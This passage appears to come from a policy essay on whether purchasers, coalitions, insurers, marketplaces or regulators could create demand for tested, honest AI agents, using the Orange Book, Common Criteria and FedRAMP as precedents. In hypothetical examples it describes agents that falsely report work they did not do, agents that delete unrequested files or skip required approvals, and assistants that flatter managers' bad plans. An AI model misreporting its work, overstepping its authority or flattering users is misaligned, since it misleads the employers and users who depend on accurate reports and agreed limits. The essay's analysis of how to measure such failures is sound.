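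| The measure improves | Nobody checks whether high scorers behave better in use |

The weakest step is making sales depend on the score. Buyers can ask for a score in one sentence of a tender, but acting on it can mean giving up a cheaper or more capable product. In the 2026 surveys, buyers put accuracy, security and compliance first, and no survey linked a lost sale to a bad result on deception. Developers have little reason to compete on the score if a low one doesn't lose them sales.

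### Quality that buyers can't see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how hidden quality can ruin a market. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

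An invented example shows how this could happen with AI agents. A careful developer thoroughly trains and tests its agent to prevent false reports. The agent is worth $120 a month to a buyer and costs $110 to supply. A careless developer's agent is worth $80 and costs $60. Buyers can't tell the agents apart and think either is equally likely, so they will pay at most $100. The careful developer would lose at least $10 a month on each customer, so it leaves the market or stops the extra training and testing. Buyers can then get only an agent worth $80 to them, although some would have paid $115 for the better one.

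*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, also argues that responsible developers pay more for safety, while less cautious competitors can make similar claims at lower cost.

Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A contract that limits false reports is a guarantee. A brand helps if customers eventually find out what they bought, as they do when a car breaks down, but they may never find out that an agent misreported its work.

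A public score could help even if it is incomplete. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an experimental market where participants could hand decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems. Some participants knew nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data. Those who saw accuracy avoided bad systems much more often, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The improvement was smaller when most of the systems were bad.

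In a market with many bad systems, even participants who saw both measures handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than if they had always delegated. A behavioral score may therefore be better at steering buyers away from the worst products than toward the best. The experiment tested individuals using accurate labels, so purchasing departments with disputed scores could behave differently.

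### Why each buyer would rather someone else paid

Suppose, in another invented example, that a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year and loses $50 each time it fails. It can choose between two models that cost the same:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failure rate | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Failures per year | 500 | 200 |
| Annual loss | $25,000 | $10,000 |

Model B is worth $15,000 a year more to this company. A test that can tell the models apart could plausibly cost $100,000, since detecting the difference with the usual confidence would take about 6,100 independent runs of each model, at about $8 a run. Seven such companies would gain $105,000 a year between them, so the test pays for itself within a year only if at least seven share it.

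The estimate of seven buyers is optimistic because it assumes that all of them would have bought Model A without the test. If they had picked at random, half would have chosen Model B anyway, so the average saving would be $7,500 and the test would need 14 buyers.

Sharing the cost is difficult because a published result is just as useful to companies that didn't pay for it. Each of the seven would pay about $14,300 to save $15,000, while a company that waited for the results would save that amount without paying anything. But if one of the seven waited, the other six would pay $100,000 to save $90,000, so they should cancel the test.

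The group could show the results only to members, which would give companies a reason to join. But fewer buyers would then see the scores, so developers would feel less pressure to improve them.

An organization that runs more than about 670,000 tasks a year could justify buying the test on its own, because the better model saves 15 cents per task.

### Whether safety already sells

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that business customers will pay for safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that putting safety first has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'.

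Kahn's article also supports a simpler explanation, that buyers choose models for performance and price. The design company Figma chose Claude for a product because it wrote good code, and Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations. An IBM executive said that a product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. Most of the people who cite safety as a reason for choosing Claude are employed by Anthropic or its partners, and much of what they describe is security or reliability. These customers' choices don't show that they compared models' rates of deception.

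A developer's good reputation can also reduce demand for a score. A buyer that already trusts the developer may see no need to test its models, and the developer with the best reputation has the most to lose from a test that ranks it second.

### The Orange Book

Buyers have a longer record of trying to create a common measure in computer security. In 1983, the US Defense Department published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Government evaluators assigned products to classes. Class C2 required ordinary protections such as control over who could open a file. Higher classes added "mandatory" controls, which could stop a program from copying secret data into a file that people without clearance could read.

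The department expected vendors to reach C2 quickly and then move to higher classes. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that only two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluation at class B2 or above by 1990. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security evaluation that year because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 system but gave it to another company rather than continue to market it.

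Officials then tried to create demand for the lower class, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most major vendors sought the rating once government purchases depended on it. Completed evaluations of all classes rose from 2 in 1987 to 17 in 1994.

The ratings did distinguish between products. IBM's security product RACF got only C1 in 1984, apparently because new files could contain data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the product too much. A competing product included the protection and earned C2.

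Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents, even for the lower classes. Vendors hired staff and contractors to write them for the evaluators, not for the engineers building the product. A National Academies report found more security features on the market by 1990, and noted that vendors often adapted older products to reach class B1.

So products gained real protections as well as paperwork, but it is unclear how many vendors would have added those protections anyway. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later worked on security at Microsoft, thinks the program did more harm than good. He concludes that government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built products, and that customers didn't value the specific changes it required.

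A test for false reports has better prospects in one respect, because banks and defense agencies both want to know whether an agent did the work it reported. By contrast, few commercial customers needed controls designed for military secrets.

### The Common Criteria

The Orange Book's successor, the Common Criteria, is an international standard under which accredited laboratories evaluate products. From July 2002, US policy required evaluation of commercial security products bought for national security systems. The number of products evaluated under the US program rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, according to *Information Assurance*, a 2006 GAO audit.

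The evaluations improved some products. Program officials told GAO that they found flaws in nearly all the products they evaluated and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved their development process.

But a vendor could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. *Chain of trust* (2024) found cases where vendors narrowed the certified scope after someone discovered a vulnerability. A vendor could do the same under AIUC-1, because the vendor chooses which agent to certify.

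GAO couldn't tell whether certified products had become safer, because the program had not collected data on flaws and fixes. Officials blamed nondisclosure agreements between vendors and laboratories for the missing data. Lipner says that when independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better under attack than others.

Later data are more mixed. *sec-certs* (2023) matched certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities. A product's assurance level was almost unrelated to its number of known vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.02), but products evaluated to a higher level had somewhat less severe vulnerabilities on average (−0.28). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that a higher level always goes with a lower figure. The comparison covers only certified products, so it can't show whether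 certification made them safer. The study also found a vendor that took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when its product was certified.

*SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review by a former evaluator, explains part of the gap between certification and security. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covers one version in one configuration and might not cover the features customers use most.

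The measure eventually improved. The US program now requires every product in a category to meet the same requirements, whereas vendors used to have more freedom to define their own. Lipner describes a broader move from reviewing design documents to running narrow tests of specified features. AI buyers could start with narrow tests too, using one set of tasks for all customer-service agents and another for all coding agents. They could also require vendors to disclose failures in use, so that testers could check whether agents with better scores fail less often.

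### FedRAMP

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to spread the cost of security reviews by letting one review of a cloud service serve many agencies. A vendor pays an outside firm to assess its service, and FedRAMP reviews the result.

ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported on the review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. In 2020, reviewers began asking for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail, but Microsoft never provided enough. Microsoft says its documentation was comprehensive.

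By late 2024, the reviewers were still not confident they could assess the product's security. FedRAMP authorized it anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because agencies across the government had been allowed to deploy it during the review and were already using it.

The assessors' incentives made this worse. According to a former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official assessment and its recommendation of the product. FedRAMP had set up a confidential channel for such warnings because firms might not put them in reports that their clients would read.

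This case shows that FedRAMP's documents and authorization can fail to establish that a product is secure. ProPublica investigated one difficult review and didn't compare security across the market, so its findings don't show whether cloud services in general became safer.

Federal agencies could repeat the mistake with AI. ProPublica also reported that in 2025 the government arranged for agencies to use ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. Agencies that build their work around a cheap model will find it harder to drop if it later fails a test. They should test these models before adopting them widely, with funding that doesn't depend on the vendor. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million.

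### Who could start it

**A large government buyer** could pay for a test on its own and require every bidder to take it. GSA already has a platform where agencies can try several models, and a contract clause that lets the government test them. The main weakness of relying on such a buyer is political. A new administration can change what the test measures, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may use its purchasing power to remove a developer's safeguards.

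A coalition of buyers could split the cost of a test. If the GovAI Coalition charged each of its 900 member agencies $200, it would raise $180,000, more than the example test costs. Agencies might still leave others to pay, so the coalition could publish the results for everyone but let only contributors help choose the tasks.

The coalition would also need to get vendors to take part. In their interviews, Kuehnert and colleagues raised possible rewards such as badges, preferred listing in a marketplace and faster contract processing. Faster processing would be valuable to small vendors, but the coalition should tie it to a test result, because tying it to a completed form would give vendors another reason to get better at filling in forms.

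**Insurers** cover many buyers, so losses that look small to each buyer can add up for them. An insurer covering 50 companies like the one in the example would have up to $750,000 a year at stake, enough to justify a $100,000 test. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits could supply the standardized data insurers need to price AI risks. But an insurer that pays for good data may keep them secret from competitors, and flattery rarely leads to a claim.

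Cloud marketplaces may be the best place to show a score. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from several developers, so they could display an independent failure rate beside each model's price, where buyers would see it without having to ask. But these companies have a financial interest in some of the models they sell. Kahn reports that Amazon has committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic and that Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Google develops its own models. An outside tester would have to produce the scores, and each marketplace would have to show them even when the models it has a stake in did badly.

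The most promising start is probably for a large government buyer or a coalition of buyers to pay for one narrow test, such as one that measures how often agents claim to have done work they didn't do. The buyer or coalition should publish the results and reject the worst products. Marketplaces and insurers could then use the scores without first agreeing on a test.

### Whether buyers would reward the wrong behavior

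Greater demand for well-behaved AI may not mean greater demand for honest AI. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. Her question for any model was "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

A test of whether agents follow users' instructions can catch an agent that deletes files nobody told it to touch, but it works poorly when a user asks for something the employer has forbidden. If an employee tells an agent to skip a required approval and it does, the employee is satisfied, but the agent has exceeded the authority the company gave it. The agent would still score well, so the test needs to include cases in which the user and the company want different things.

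Sycophancy is harder to address through buyers' demand because customers may enjoy it. In a hypothetical pilot, 200 managers try two assistants. The first praises most of their plans and gets an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. The second finds real mistakes and gets 4.1. If the purchasing department relies on these ratings, it buys the first, and the other vendor learns to make its assistant more agreeable, so more demand would make models more sycophantic.

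There is reason to expect companies to choose less flattering products than individual users do, because a company bears the loss when an AI praises a manager's bad plan. Amodei argues that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers, because companies that earn money from attention have a reason to make their products addictive. He has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is plausible where the buyer checks results, and weaker where the buyer judges the product by users and renewals. It is unclear how often organizations, as opposed to individuals, choose the more flattering product.

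Buyers can reduce the risk by having someone other than the user judge the answers. In the pilot, the company could plant errors in the plans, as in the law-firm test. The flattering assistant would score worse on that test, however much the managers liked it.

### Whether regulation or liability would work better

Buyers' demand reflects only the losses that buyers bear. Suppose that in the example with Models A and B, $40 of each $50 loss falls on the company's customers, who wait longer for refunds or miss deadlines. The better model is then worth only $3,000 a year to the company, and it would take 34 companies to pay for the test, although the total harm hasn't changed.

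Liability could fix this by making the company compensate its customers. The full $50 would count again, and seven companies would be enough. Liability could also create demand for a score directly, because a hospital accused of negligence would want to show that it chose its agent carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a credible audit would help document reasonable care.

But lawsuits have the same weakness as insurance claims: they suit a deleted database much better than they suit flattery.

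Regulation can apply before anyone is harmed. It could require every developer to take the test and pay for it, so no buyer could leave the cost to others. It would also cover developers whose customers don't care about the result, and protect careful developers from competitors that skip the expense.

Economic theory offers some support for regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one developer that supplies several competing companies. It finds that seeking profit can lead both the developer and its customers to invest in safety, but that imposing a minimum safety level on either leads to more investment. The paper also cites earlier work in which well-meant rules could reduce investment. These results come from models, so the effect of an actual rule would depend on how regulators wrote and enforced it.

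The case for regulation is strongest for harm to people outside the sale, such as website owners attacked by other companies' agents, because buyers have little reason to pay to protect them.

Regulators enforcing a ban on deceptive agents would still need a way to measure deception, and buyers whose tenders demand trustworthy agents have the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that existing AI rules contain few substantive standards for auditors to apply. It also warns against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits, which would reduce the pressure on developers to behave well without producing better evidence.

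Government purchasing could come before regulation. A government can test 20 agents for its own use this year and correct the test when it misses something, at the risk of a few bad purchases. Once it knows how well the scores predict failures in ordinary work, lawmakers could require the test for products whose failures mostly hurt people who didn't buy them.
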